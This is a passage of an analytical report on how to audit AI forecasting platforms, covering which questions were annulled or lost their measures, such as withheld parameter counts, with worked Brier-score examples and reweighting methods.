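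The revenue question left out Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because Binksmith and colleagues thought it would be too hard to separate those companies' AI revenue from the rest of their income. Without some of the largest companies, the question would only partly match a development such as "AI revenue grew almost fivefold across the industry".

The auditor should record coverage and accuracy in separate columns. The revenue question was open more than a year before its deadline, but the median forecast was about half the actual revenue.

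Some questions are about a development, but their outcome may not depend on it. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* stood at 51% at one point, with 50 traders. If nobody published a decisive result, the question was to resolve to its author's estimate of whether an existing AI system could beat the community, given four months of an engineer's time. Traders were therefore partly forecasting the author's opinion.

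Coverage can be measured only by starting from events and searching for matching questions. Starting from known questions and looking for events to match them, as in the table, would always give full coverage. The auditor should also keep the search terms and dates for each platform, since a search may miss a question that is worded differently. If 8 of 20 developments have matching questions, the estimated coverage is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. Separate counts for benchmarks, business, policy and harm are more useful than the total, but a sample of 20 is too small to split four ways.

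The test measures coverage and cannot estimate how forecasters would have scored on the missing questions. The list includes only developments that happened and leaves out everything people expected or feared that did not, so questions based on it would nearly all have resolved yes. Scoring only those questions would make forecasters look too cautious, as scoring only early resolutions does.

An older list of possible events can fill that gap. For *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 21 AI experts and three superforecasters named events that would substantially change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these into 75 forecasting questions. An auditor could check how many of the questions had a counterpart on Metaculus or Manifold, whether or not the event occurred. The list is not fully independent, because forecasters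 helped to write it, but its makers chose questions for their importance and did not need to attract traders.

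## Checking which questions were annulled, and why

An annulled question is not scored, but its forecast is public and its answer can often be found. An auditor can therefore work out how much excluding the question could have changed the measured accuracy, which isn't possible for questions that were never written.

### What each platform does with a failed question

Metaculus administrators resolve a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, because reports conflict or an expected data source is no longer available. They annul a question when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them, or when one of its assumptions proved false. In competitions, Metaculus decides every outcome at its sole discretion, and if it later corrects one, it generally does not change the prizes.

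The other platforms give the decision to different people.

| Platform | Who decides | What happens if no clear outcome exists |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Site administrators | No forecast earns a score |
| Manifold | The question's creator or a site moderator | N/A cancels every trade and returns the play money |
| Polymarket | Proposers on an approved list post a bond and propose an outcome; holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on disputes | The market can settle 50–50, so every share pays half a dollar |
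| Kalshi | The exchange, under each contract's published rules | The exchange can pay out at a price between zero and one dollar |

These differences affect what a forecast means. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of a clear yes, a 70% chance of a clear no and a 10% chance of an unclear outcome. On Metaculus or Manifold, an unclear outcome doesn't change anyone's score or balance, so the best forecast is the chance of yes among the clear outcomes, 0.20 / 0.90 = 22%. On Polymarket, where an unclear outcome settles 50–50, a yes share is worth 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 25 cents. A possible 50–50 settlement pulls prices towards 50%.

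An auditor should count a 50–50 settlement as annulled. Entering it as an outcome of 0.5 would give a 60% forecast a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01, even though the settlement doesn't show whether the forecast was accurate. The same problem arises on Manifold when creators resolve a question to a percentage.

### How often it happens

The best known annulment rate is for Metaculus as a whole. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put it at about 8% historically, but they don't explain how they counted. If their figure includes the planned annulments in conditional pairs, the true failure rate is lower. In the 2025 tournament with professional forecasters, Metaculus annulled 4 of 100 questions.

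Nobody seems to have published an annulment rate for AI questions alone. In its 2023 analysis, Metaculus counted the AI questions that had resolved but not those it had annulled. Prieto found that 42 of Open Philanthropy's 111 questions had not resolved unambiguously by June 2023, but did not separate the annulled ones from those still pending, so the share annulled by then could have been anything from zero to 38%.

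There are reasons to expect more than 8%. In questions about benchmarks, it is often unclear whether an AI system may search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts. Metaculus also warns that covering every possible outcome gets harder the longer-term a question is, and many AI questions are long-term.

The auditor can calculate the annulment rate from the question list by taking the questions that were due, leaving out planned annulments, and dividing the number annulled by the number annulled or scored. The estimate is rough when the set is small. If 8 of 100 questions were annulled, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%.

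Ready-made datasets are no use for checking annulments. *FOReCAst* (2025), a test of AI forecasters built from Metaculus questions, includes only questions with a definite resolution and at least 100 forecasts. It also excludes questions that were resolved subjectively. Those choices make sense for a test, but anyone who calculates an annulment rate from the dataset will get zero.

### Why the reason matters

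An annulment causes no bias on average if its cause is unrelated to how good the forecasts were. The auditor should therefore read the resolution criteria and comments on each annulled question and record why it was annulled.

| Reason | What went wrong | Likely effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed wording | The criteria allow two readings or do not cover what happened | None if someone spots the flaw early; hides misses if a surprising event exposes it |
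| False premise | Something the question took for granted was untrue | Can hide hits or misses |
| Missing source | Nobody published the necessary figure | Usually none, unless the publisher's silence is related to the result |
| Disputed outcome | Reports conflict about what happened | Either direction, mostly on close calls |

Flawed wording is most worrying when the flaw appears only when the question is due to be resolved. Question writers try to cover every outcome that seems possible, so the outcomes their criteria miss tend to be ones they did not expect. Forecasters probably did not expect them either, so annulling such a question removes forecasts that were likely to be bad.

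Complaints can add to this effect, because few forecasters complain about a question they got right. When a result surprises most of them, most have a motive to look for faults in the wording. Metaculus partly guards against this by requiring stronger evidence for a complaint about wording if nobody raised the problem while the question was open.

Annulling a question because its premise was false can remove an easy success from a forecaster's record. Metaculus asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. It resolved the question as ambiguous because Facebook had added one before the question opened. Any forecaster who had noticed this would have predicted nearly 100% and, if the question had resolved as yes, would have received a nearly perfect score, close to zero.

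Annulment can also remove a serious error from the record. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* concerned a Turing test competition, in which programs tried to pass as human. The five forecasters' median date was July 2031, and they gave only a 0.5% chance to any date after 2100. The competition has not been held since 2019, which is probably why the question resolved as ambiguous. If the prize never returns, "after 2100" would have been the correct answer, and the forecasts would have scored very badly.

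Sources are often missing by accident, as when a US government shutdown stopped the collection of data needed for one of Bosse and colleagues' questions. With AI companies, the more usual cause is secrecy. Barnett (2022), in *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*, asked how much computation OpenAI would use to train the model. OpenAI published neither that figure nor the number of parameters, and the question resolved as ambiguous on 1 January 2025. The community's median forecast was 3.89 billion petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ calculations). Epoch AI's estimate is about 21 billion, more than five times as much, so the annulment probably removed a large underestimate from the forecasting record.

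Some questions can resolve yes but can't practically resolve no, for instance because proving that something never happened would take too much research. If the site scored the questions that resolved yes and annulled the rest, the best forecast would be 100%, however unlikely the event. Metaculus says such questions create bad incentives unless it annuls them, so the auditor should check whether it also annulled those where the event happened.

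The date of the annulment is useful evidence even when the reason is unclear. If the administrators annulled a question long before anyone could know the answer, they cannot have been reacting to the result.

### Question 7401: when would GPT-4 arrive?

Between 18 June and 1 September 2021, 37 people made forecasts on Barnett's question *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* The median forecast was 21 August 2022. The question resolved as ambiguous on 1 January 2023, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

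The timing and the word "if" suggest why the question was annulled. It was resolved on the first day of 2023, which would make sense if it covered announcements only up to the end of 2022. An ordinary date question would then have resolved as later than its last date. But this one was conditional on GPT-4 being created, and on 1 January nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had been. OpenAI later disclosed that it had finished training the model in August 2022, so the condition was already true and "later than 2022" would have been a correct answer.

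Taken at face value, the forecast was 205 days too early. When the question closed, the median implied a wait of 354 days, but the actual wait was 559 days, which is 58% longer.

The forecast can also be restated as a yes/no question about whether OpenAI would announce GPT-4 before 2023. A median in August 2022 implies a probability of at least 50%, and the answer was no, so the Brier score would have been between 0.25 and 1. Adding that question to the 64 binary questions in Metaculus's 2023 analysis would have raised the average score from 0.207 to between 0.208 and 0.219.

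If a question asks when something will happen but is annulled unless it happens by a cutoff, the question is scored only when the event comes early enough. One such question barely changes the average, but many would bias the record. This resembles surprisingly-early bias, except that waiting does not remove it, because forecasts of the late events are never scored. The GPT-5 question on Metaculus avoided the problem by asking only when OpenAI would announce the model. If OpenAI had missed the question's last date, the forecasters would have received a bad score.

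However, the 205 days may not be a real error. Forecasters who expected an annulment if GPT-4 missed the cutoff had no reason to put any probability after it. Someone who saw only a 30% chance of an announcement before 2023 could still have honestly given August 2022 as their median date, assuming the announcement came before 2023. The auditor can't tell how many of the 37 read the question that way. The best course is to list the question as annulled, note both readings, and report the average with and without it.

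### The coffee question and two others from the AI record

The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus. In the 2025 contest, Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether they could do so through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. The question had 1,298 forecasters and a community prediction of 75.1%. It opened on 10 January 2025 and was annulled on 30 January, eleven months before its deadline.

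The early date makes it unlikely that Metaculus was hiding a forecasting failure. A reader who called it a favourite question blamed the wording, commenting on Astral Codex Ten that the hardest part is asking the right question with all the necessary carve-outs. OpenAI may have exposed a gap in the wording on 23 January, when it released Operator, an AI agent that could order things through a web browser. If using Operator to order from a delivery site counted, the answer may have been yes within two weeks of the question opening. If the question required a feature that Starbucks had built or approved, the answer was probably no, since the company's ChatGPT app dates from April 2026, according to *Starbucks wants you to ask ChatGPT about what coffee to get* (Bove, 2026).

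The two readings give very different scores. A 75.1% forecast earns 0.062 if the answer is yes and 0.564 if it is no.

The effect on the contest is still small. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that the community averaged 0.17 on the 32 binary questions with a definite outcome. Including the coffee question would give

(32 × 0.17 + 0.062) / 33 = 0.167 if yes

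(32 × 0.17 + 0.564) / 33 = 0.182 if no

This assumes that nothing else is missing, but the sources disagree on the number of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* gives 33, which would leave only the coffee question unscored. Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) lists 36. If the other three were also unscored binary questions, and their forecasts were unknown, the average could be from 0.15 to 0.25. Finding out what happened to those three would be more useful than settling the dispute over the coffee question.

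Other annulments may have removed successful forecasts. Metaculus' *Will a Gemini model be ranked #1 overall* (2025) asked about the rankings at the end of June 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The forecast on 14 June was 69.6%. A Gemini model appears to have ranked first at the end of the month, in which case the forecast would have scored a respectable 0.09.

Another annulled question may have hidden a forecast that was too late, unlike the GPT-4 forecast, which was too early. Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021) was about AI's skill at making Metaculus forecasts. The version that Metaculus shows as annulled had a median of August 2032. On a related question, forecasters gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030. The two questions have different criteria, but the 98% forecast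 suggests that 2032 was too late. An audit of due questions would leave the annulled question out anyway, because it was scheduled to resolve in 2300.

### How much could the missing scores matter?

When an auditor can't settle the annulled questions, it is still possible to calculate the best and worst averages they could have produced. Suppose a set has 100 binary questions. The 92 scored questions average 0.18, and the other 8 were annulled. A Brier score can't be below 0 or above 1, so the average for the full set must lie between

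(92 × 0.18 + 8 × 0) / 100 = 0.166

(92 × 0.18 + 8 × 1) / 100 = 0.246

The width of this range, 0.08, is simply the share of questions that were annulled. No assumption about the reasons is necessary.

Applying the same method to the 2023 dispute shows that it could settle little. If 8% of Metaculus's AI questions were annulled and it scored 0.207 on the rest, its average over the full set could be anywhere from 0.190 to 0.270. That range includes both the rival figure of 0.237 and the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%. The upper end is very unlikely, since it would require every annulled forecast to have been both certain and wrong.

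Looking up the forecasts on the annulled questions narrows the range. A forecast of p can score only (1 − p)² or p², which differ by |2p − 1|. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Suppose the community's forecasts on the 8 annulled questions were as follows.

| Forecast | Better possible score | Worse possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
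| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Total | 0.625 | 4.825 |

The 92 scored questions contribute 16.56 points, so the full-set average lies between 0.172 (17.185 / 100) and 0.214 (21.385 / 100). Knowing the forecasts narrows the range from 0.080 to 0.042.

Less confident forecasts would narrow the range further. If all eight had been 50%, the average would be 0.186 whatever the outcomes. If all eight had been 95%, the range would run from 0.166 to 0.238, almost as wide as with no information. The auditor should therefore investigate the most confident forecasts first. In the table, learning the outcome of the 5% question would narrow the range by 0.009, while learning the outcome of the 60% question would narrow it by only 0.002.

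The same method works for the CRPS when the analyst rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1, as Metaculus did in 2023, because the score then also has limits of 0 and 1. The log score has no lower limit, since a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that happens scores minus infinity. Without the forecasts, an auditor therefore can't set a lower limit on an average log score.

### Should the platform have annulled them?

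Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will lose points for something other than bad forecasting, whatever the outcome. Their combined forecast is also hard to use, because it mixes answers to two different questions. Annulling the question avoids forcing an outcome and recording a false result.

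The argument for resolving a question by its intent is that readers care more about the event than the fine print. A strictly literal resolution can also mislead. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* mentions an AI result that met a question's technical requirements but had not been submitted to a journal, which the criteria also required. Kalshi's market on whether the US government would forgive student debt counted only forgiveness by law or executive order. When the government announced debt relief by another route, traders who had correctly predicted the policy lost money.

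But intent is often unclear, and people disagree about it most when the result is surprising. If resolvers regularly go by intent, forecasters have to predict the resolver's judgment as well as the event. Metaculus allows this in a limited way for questions it considers especially important, by naming in advance a person or group, called a Resolution Council, to choose the outcome that fits best.

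Annulment is usually the better choice for a contest with prizes, because fairness between competitors matters most. Because an auditor has no prizes to award, they can leave the official result alone and record a second outcome, based on the question's evident intent, in a separate column. Whoever chooses that outcome should not see the community's forecast first. If two people working separately disagree, the question should stay unresolved and keep both possible scores.

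## Finding questions whose measure disappeared or changed

A clearly worded question can still fail if the figure it depends on is no longer published. If developers start improving AI in ways the figure doesn't reflect, the question can still resolve, but its answer will be a poor measure of progress.

The quickest way to find these questions is to check their sources. The auditor lists every source in the resolution criteria, such as a company's technical reports or a leaderboard, and notes when each one last published the figure and whether the method has changed since. Dozens of questions can depend on one source, including open questions that nobody will be able to settle when they fall due.

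### How parameter counts went missing

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and for years their total was a popular measure of AI progress. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024).

The last of those figures is unofficial, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size when it announced the model in March 2023. Anthropic released its first Claude model the same day and didn't give its size either. Google reported 540 billion parameters for PaLM in April 2022 but kept the size of PaLM 2 secret in May 2023. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, still disclose their parameter counts. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) lists 1 trillion for Kimi K2.5 and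 744 billion for GLM-5. The missing counts are therefore mainly those of the best-known commercial models, which most questions were about.

The parameter count had also become ambiguous. A dense model uses all its parameters for every word, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. It therefore has a total count and a much smaller active count. A trader on Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* asked how to count parameters in such a model. The market's creator replied that the journalist or OpenAI employee who reported the figure would decide how to count them.

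### What became of the parameter questions

Seventy forecasters answered Metaculus question 14327, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*. Their median forecast was 1.765 trillion parameters, and the middle half of the probability ran from 1.678 to 1.849 trillion. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.

If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the median forecast was only 2% too low, and the annulment removed an excellent forecast. But a figure of 1.76 trillion had been circulating since a leak in June 2023, and the forecasters had probably copied it. A score at closing would mostly have measured whether they followed the news. To find out what they expected before the leak, an auditor needs their forecasts from that time.

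*Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020) allowed any architecture, and Metaculus resolved it as yes without trouble in March 2022. The community forecast was 90%, which earns a Brier score of 0.01. Yet Manifold's *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* traded at 20% at one point, even though Metaculus had already resolved that very similar question as yes. In the Manifold discussion, one trader gave the public record as 10 trillion parameters, and another asked whether joining 1,400 copies of Llama 2 and training the result briefly would count.

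The Metaculus question *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) excluded mixture-of-experts models and had a deadline of 1 January 2026. The community's forecast was 28% at one point and 15% at another. No developer has announced a dense model that large, so the answer is almost certainly no, which would give the 28% forecast a Brier score of 0.08 and the 15% forecast a score of 0.02.

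Arithmetic supports that answer. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, and a common rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would then need

6 × 10¹⁴ × (20 × 10¹⁴) = 1.2 × 10³⁰ calculations

That is 2,400 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known model in September 2025 according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Secrecy does little harm to a question whose threshold is so far above the largest known model.

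The market on GPT-5 is much closer to its threshold, and it remains open even though GPT-5 has been released. Its price was 93%, with 54 traders. The creator plans to wait until 2030 for confirmation from OpenAI, Microsoft or a journalist with an official source.

### Would the missing answers have been misses?

Models started getting smaller soon after developers stopped publishing parameter counts. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in December 2024 that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then.

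Erdil inferred the sizes from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. A larger model needs more hardware time for each token, so GPT-4o was probably much smaller. Erdil warned that the 200 billion figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Several changes made smaller models attractive. Because ChatGPT was popular, companies spent far more on running models, which made it worth training a small model for longer. New research favoured using training budgets for more data and fewer parameters. Developers also learned to train small models to imitate larger ones. Reasoning models had to be cheap to run because they write many hidden tokens before answering.

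Extending the old trend to OpenAI's main model at the end of 2024 would have given an error of a factor of about 50, but the questions left without answers did not require that forecast. GPT-4 was still on the rising part of the curve, and Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, which included GPT-5, would be larger than GPT-4. If they were larger, the 93% on Manifold was a good forecast.

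The question most exposed to the reversal, Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained*, is still open and covers models trained before 2030. Its median forecast fell from 2.08 quadrillion parameters, with 50 forecasters, to about 1 quadrillion, with 51. Even the lower figure is over 500 times GPT-4's estimated size. Erdil guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more computation for each answer, would beat models of 100 trillion. If he is right, the forecast could be far too high, although an experimental model built only to set a record might still reach it.

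### Estimating model size from outside

Two methods published in 2026 try to recover the missing counts by testing what a model has memorised.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A model can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning, so it must have stored the fact, and larger models can store more. Li fits a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of size for open-weight models, then uses it to estimate the size of a model from its accuracy when the size is secret.

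The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. That estimate depended heavily on how Li scored wrong answers. Models lost points for each one, but their score on a tier could not fall below zero. Small models guess wrongly on most of the hard questions, so this floor raised their scores and flattened the line relating accuracy to size. As a result, a small gain in accuracy implied a very large increase in size. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. Without the floor and those questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

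Li now reports ranges that extend about threefold in either direction. For models that often refuse to answer, these ranges are only lower bounds, because refusing looks the same as not knowing.

Nikolić estimates a model's size from how well it predicts the next word in 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nikolić tested this on 19 dense models of known size, leaving each one out of the fitting when estimating its size, and every estimate was within a factor of two. The method underestimates the size of mixture-of-experts models, so Nikolić publishes only lower bounds for models whose size is secret. On 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, every bound was correct, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

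The table compares the results for two models, in trillions of parameters.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and price (Erdil) | 0.2 | |
| Obscure facts (Li), first version | 0.72 | 5.3 |
| Obscure facts, without the floor and flawed questions | | 1.4 |
| Famous texts (Nikolić), lower bound | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The highest figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lowest. The figures do not strictly contradict each other, because a lower bound is compatible with any larger size. If the bound for Opus captures between 11% and 86% of its size, as on the 16 models of known size, the true count is between 0.5 and 3.9 trillion parameters. That range includes the corrected estimate of 1.4 trillion but not the original 5.3 trillion, though 16 models are too few to rule out the original estimate.

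The first version of Li's method estimates that GPT-5 has about 4.1 trillion parameters, and the corrected version estimates about 1.3 trillion. Either estimate would resolve the GPT-5 market as yes. But if the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-5 really exceeds 1 trillion parameters is 98% under the first version and 61% under the corrected one.

### Risk ratings, benchmarks and leaderboards

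Parameter counts disappeared because companies stopped publishing them, but a measure can also disappear because a company abolishes it. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, which voided the question.

Including the persuasion question would have lowered the average Brier score on the survey's risk questions from 0.26 to 0.23 if the answer was no, or raised it to 0.28 if the answer was yes. OpenAI never gave a model a high persuasion rating before dropping the category, so the answer, read literally, is no, and the annulment removed a forecast slightly better than the average. It is not known whether OpenAI would have given a model that rating by December under the old framework.

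A company that controls its own ratings might drop a category because it expects an embarrassing result. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so. Some respondents had expected companies to hide dangerous abilities, for instance by not reporting high scores on Cybench. This expectation probably contributed to the low median forecast on that benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified, the survey's software-repair benchmark, kept producing scores while it became a less useful measure. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, about seven points too high. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions.

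Exposure during training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the published figure can be too high or too low. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws were holding the 2025 scores down to 80%, because earlier analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. In its own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. A single model scoring 88% would therefore have had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined. An auditor should keep the official result, mark the measure as doubtful, and not treat the seven-point miss as solid evidence that forecasters expected too much.

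If developers stop testing on a benchmark, the last published score can remain the record even if AI has improved, which makes later forecasts of improvement look too high. The same can happen when a leaderboard closes. Papers with Code, a Meta-owned site that collected the best published results on thousands of benchmarks, closed in July 2025.

The closure came too late to affect most of the resolved questions in the Open Philanthropy tournament. Of the 69 that Prieto studied, the 32 about benchmarks were all due by February 2023. Any questions in the tournament that relied on the site and were due after July 2025 need another source. A resolver who searches individual papers instead is likely to miss some results and record too low a score.

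Papers with Code could be a poor guide even while it was running. A question about WikiText-103, a test of how well models predict text, counted only models that met a restriction on training, but the site's table also included models that didn't, which made the correct figure hard to find.

A benchmark can also run out of difficult tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which AI scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. It also reports METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of METR's existing tasks. That estimate is enough to resolve a question about whether the figure exceeds 8 hours, but not one about whether it exceeds 32. The auditor can still score a numeric forecast by calculating the CRPS only up to 16 hours.

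### Annulling, waiting or estimating

When a measure disappears, a platform can annul the question, leave it open or use an estimate from someone else.

| Response | Example | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Annul | GPT-4's size on Metaculus | The forecast has no score, which biases the average if the loss is related to accuracy |
| Leave open | GPT-5's size on Manifold | The company's decision to disclose determines whether and when the forecast is scored |
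| Estimate | Training computation at RAND | The forecast is scored against a figure that may be wrong |

Annulment, at least, is easy to see in the data. Manifold's *How many parameters does the OpenAI Sora model unveiled in February 2024* was to resolve N/A if the figure was still unknown at the end of 2025, although the creator could accept media reports that seemed reliable. Traders therefore knew in advance when the question would be annulled if no figure emerged.

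The GPT-5 market should be grouped separately from open questions that are waiting for their deadline, because the event has already happened and only the disclosure is missing. Its 93% price is also hard to interpret. If the market resolves as N/A when nobody confirms the model's size, the price is the chance that GPT-5 has more than 1 trillion parameters, given that someone confirms the figure. OpenAI might be more willing to confirm an impressive number than a disappointing one, and the price would then overstate the chance that GPT-5 passed the threshold.

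The RAND question is whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ calculations before June 2027. The organisers will resolve it using the developer's statements or, if there are none, Epoch AI's estimate, even if Epoch AI labels it speculative. This rule will nearly always produce an answer, but when there are no developer statements, forecasters are partly predicting what Epoch AI will estimate.

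Those estimates may be too high. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10²⁶ calculations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, replied there with a lower estimate that implied about half as many chips.

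The statement gives no figure for any single model and doesn't show that estimates for other companies are too high, so it would be of limited use under RAND's rule that developers' statements come first. But it shows that waiting can eventually produce information, since companies had usually kept these figures secret.

An error that always goes in the same direction does not average out. Suppose forecasters give each of ten models a 10% chance of passing a threshold, and one passes. Their true average Brier score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. If inflated estimates wrongly put another four models over the threshold, the average worsens to (5 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.41. The same error would help forecasters who gave each model a 90% chance. If nine of the ten pass, their true average is also 0.09, but it improves to 0.01 if an inflated estimate puts the tenth over too.

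Published figures can also be too low because they omit secret models. One question in the Open Philanthropy tournament asked for the most computation anyone had used to train an AI system by February 2023. The median forecast was about 57,000 petaFLOPS-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations). The question resolved at about 32,000, which made the forecast appear to be nearly double the true value.

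But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 six months before that date. Epoch AI's estimate of 21 billion petaFLOPs for GPT-4 equals about 243,000 petaFLOPS-days, over four times the forecast. If the question covered every model trained by then, including those not yet announced, the forecast was too low. Prieto's finding that forecasts about computing power were generally too high also rests on other questions, but this one may have been wrongly counted as an overestimate.

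Lower bounds again produce questions that can't practically resolve no. Nikolić's lower bound for Opus 4.6 could resolve a question about whether the model has more than 400 billion parameters only as yes, because a lower bound can't show that a model is smaller than a threshold.

### Do lost measures flatter forecasters?

Losing these questions might make forecasters look more accurate than they are. A company may publish a number while it is growing impressively and stop when the trend fails, so forecasts that extended the trend are never scored. Parameter counts seem to fit this pattern, since the largest models shrank while their sizes were secret.

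An end to growth in model size can't be why companies began keeping sizes secret, because GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3 when OpenAI withheld the figure. Companies may have continued the secrecy because their newer models were smaller.

The lost questions do not fit well either. Metaculus annulled two about training computation. One asked how much OpenAI used for GPT-4, and the median forecast was less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. The other, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), asked whether the government would officially find that a model had used at least 10²⁶ calculations. The community forecast was 90%. Metaculus probably annulled it because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had required companies to report such models.

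| Lost question | Forecast | Best available answer | What its loss hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's parameters | 1.765 trillion | About 1.8 trillion | A hit, probably copied from a leak |
| GPT-4's training computation | 3.89 billion petaFLOPs | About 21 billion | A large underestimate |
| US finding on 10²⁶ calculations | 90% | No known finding | A bad miss, if read literally |
| Higher persuasion rating at OpenAI | 40% | No, if read literally | A fair forecast |
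| GPT-5 above 1 trillion parameters | 93% | Probably yes | Probably a hit |

Two of the five forecasts missed, neither because a trend failed to continue. Training computation grew faster than forecasters expected, and the forecast on the government question probably missed because policy changed. These five are only the cases that were easy to find, so the proportions mean little, but they show that losing a measure can hide good forecasts as well as bad ones.

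Many failed extrapolations could still be scored because their sources kept publishing data. In the Open Philanthropy tournament, the median forecast for the performance per dollar of graphics chips in January 2022 was three times the actual figure, after a shortage had driven up prices. Forecasters also expected the rapid growth in papers on natural language processing to continue, and predicted about 9,600 for the year to January 2022, but the actual number was about 8,100. Chip prices and paper counts come from outside the AI companies, so the companies can't withhold them when a trend changes.

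Annulling the open questions about a retired benchmark may hide forecasts that were too low, because maintainers often retire benchmarks when AI has reached the maximum score, sometimes sooner than forecasters expected. The auditor can usually still resolve these questions. For example, if a model has already scored 95%, a question about whether AI will reach 80% resolves as yes. The auditor can't do the same for questions about the size of a secret model, because the available estimates differ by more than most forecasts do.

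## Estimating what the whole question set would have scored

After an auditor has looked up every outcome that public sources can settle, some questions will still have no score. The auditor can estimate what they would have scored in two ways. One is to give extra weight to the scored questions that resemble them. The other is to score open questions provisionally, by comparing each forecast with a later crowd forecast or market price instead of an outcome.

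### An audit of 200 questions

Suppose an auditor has listed 200 binary questions, with these results.

| | Short-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 120 | 80 |
| Due | 120 | 30 |
| Due and scored | 108, averaging 0.14 | 20, averaging 0.24 |
| Due but annulled | 12 | 0 |
| Due but lost with their measure | 0 | 10 |
| Not yet due | 0 | 50 |
| Not yet due but resolved early | 0 | 6, averaging 0.45 |

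A simple average of everything that has resolved is

(108 × 0.14 + 20 × 0.24 + 6 × 0.45) / 134 = 22.62 / 134 = 0.169

The six early resolutions are all yeses, and a score of 0.45 on a yes corresponds to a forecast of about 33%. The other 44 questions that are not yet due remain open, including all those that will resolve no. Scoring only due questions removes the six:

(108 × 0.14 + 20 × 0.24) / 128 = 19.92 / 128 = 0.156

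Fewer than one in twenty of the resolved questions had made the average worse by 0.013.

### Weighting by the chance of being scored

The 0.156 figure still underweights long-range questions. They make up 20% of the due questions (30 of 150) but only 16% of the scored ones (20 of 128), because a third of them lost their measure and were annulled, while only a tenth of the short-range questions were annulled.

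Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. The auditor sorts the questions into kinds, finds the share of each kind that has a score, and weights each scored question by one divided by that share. Here a short-range question gets a weight of 120/108 = 1.11 and a long-range question gets 30/20 = 1.5. The 108 short-range scores then count as 120 and the 20 long-range scores as 30:

(120 × 0.14 + 30 × 0.24) / 150 = 24 / 150 = 0.160

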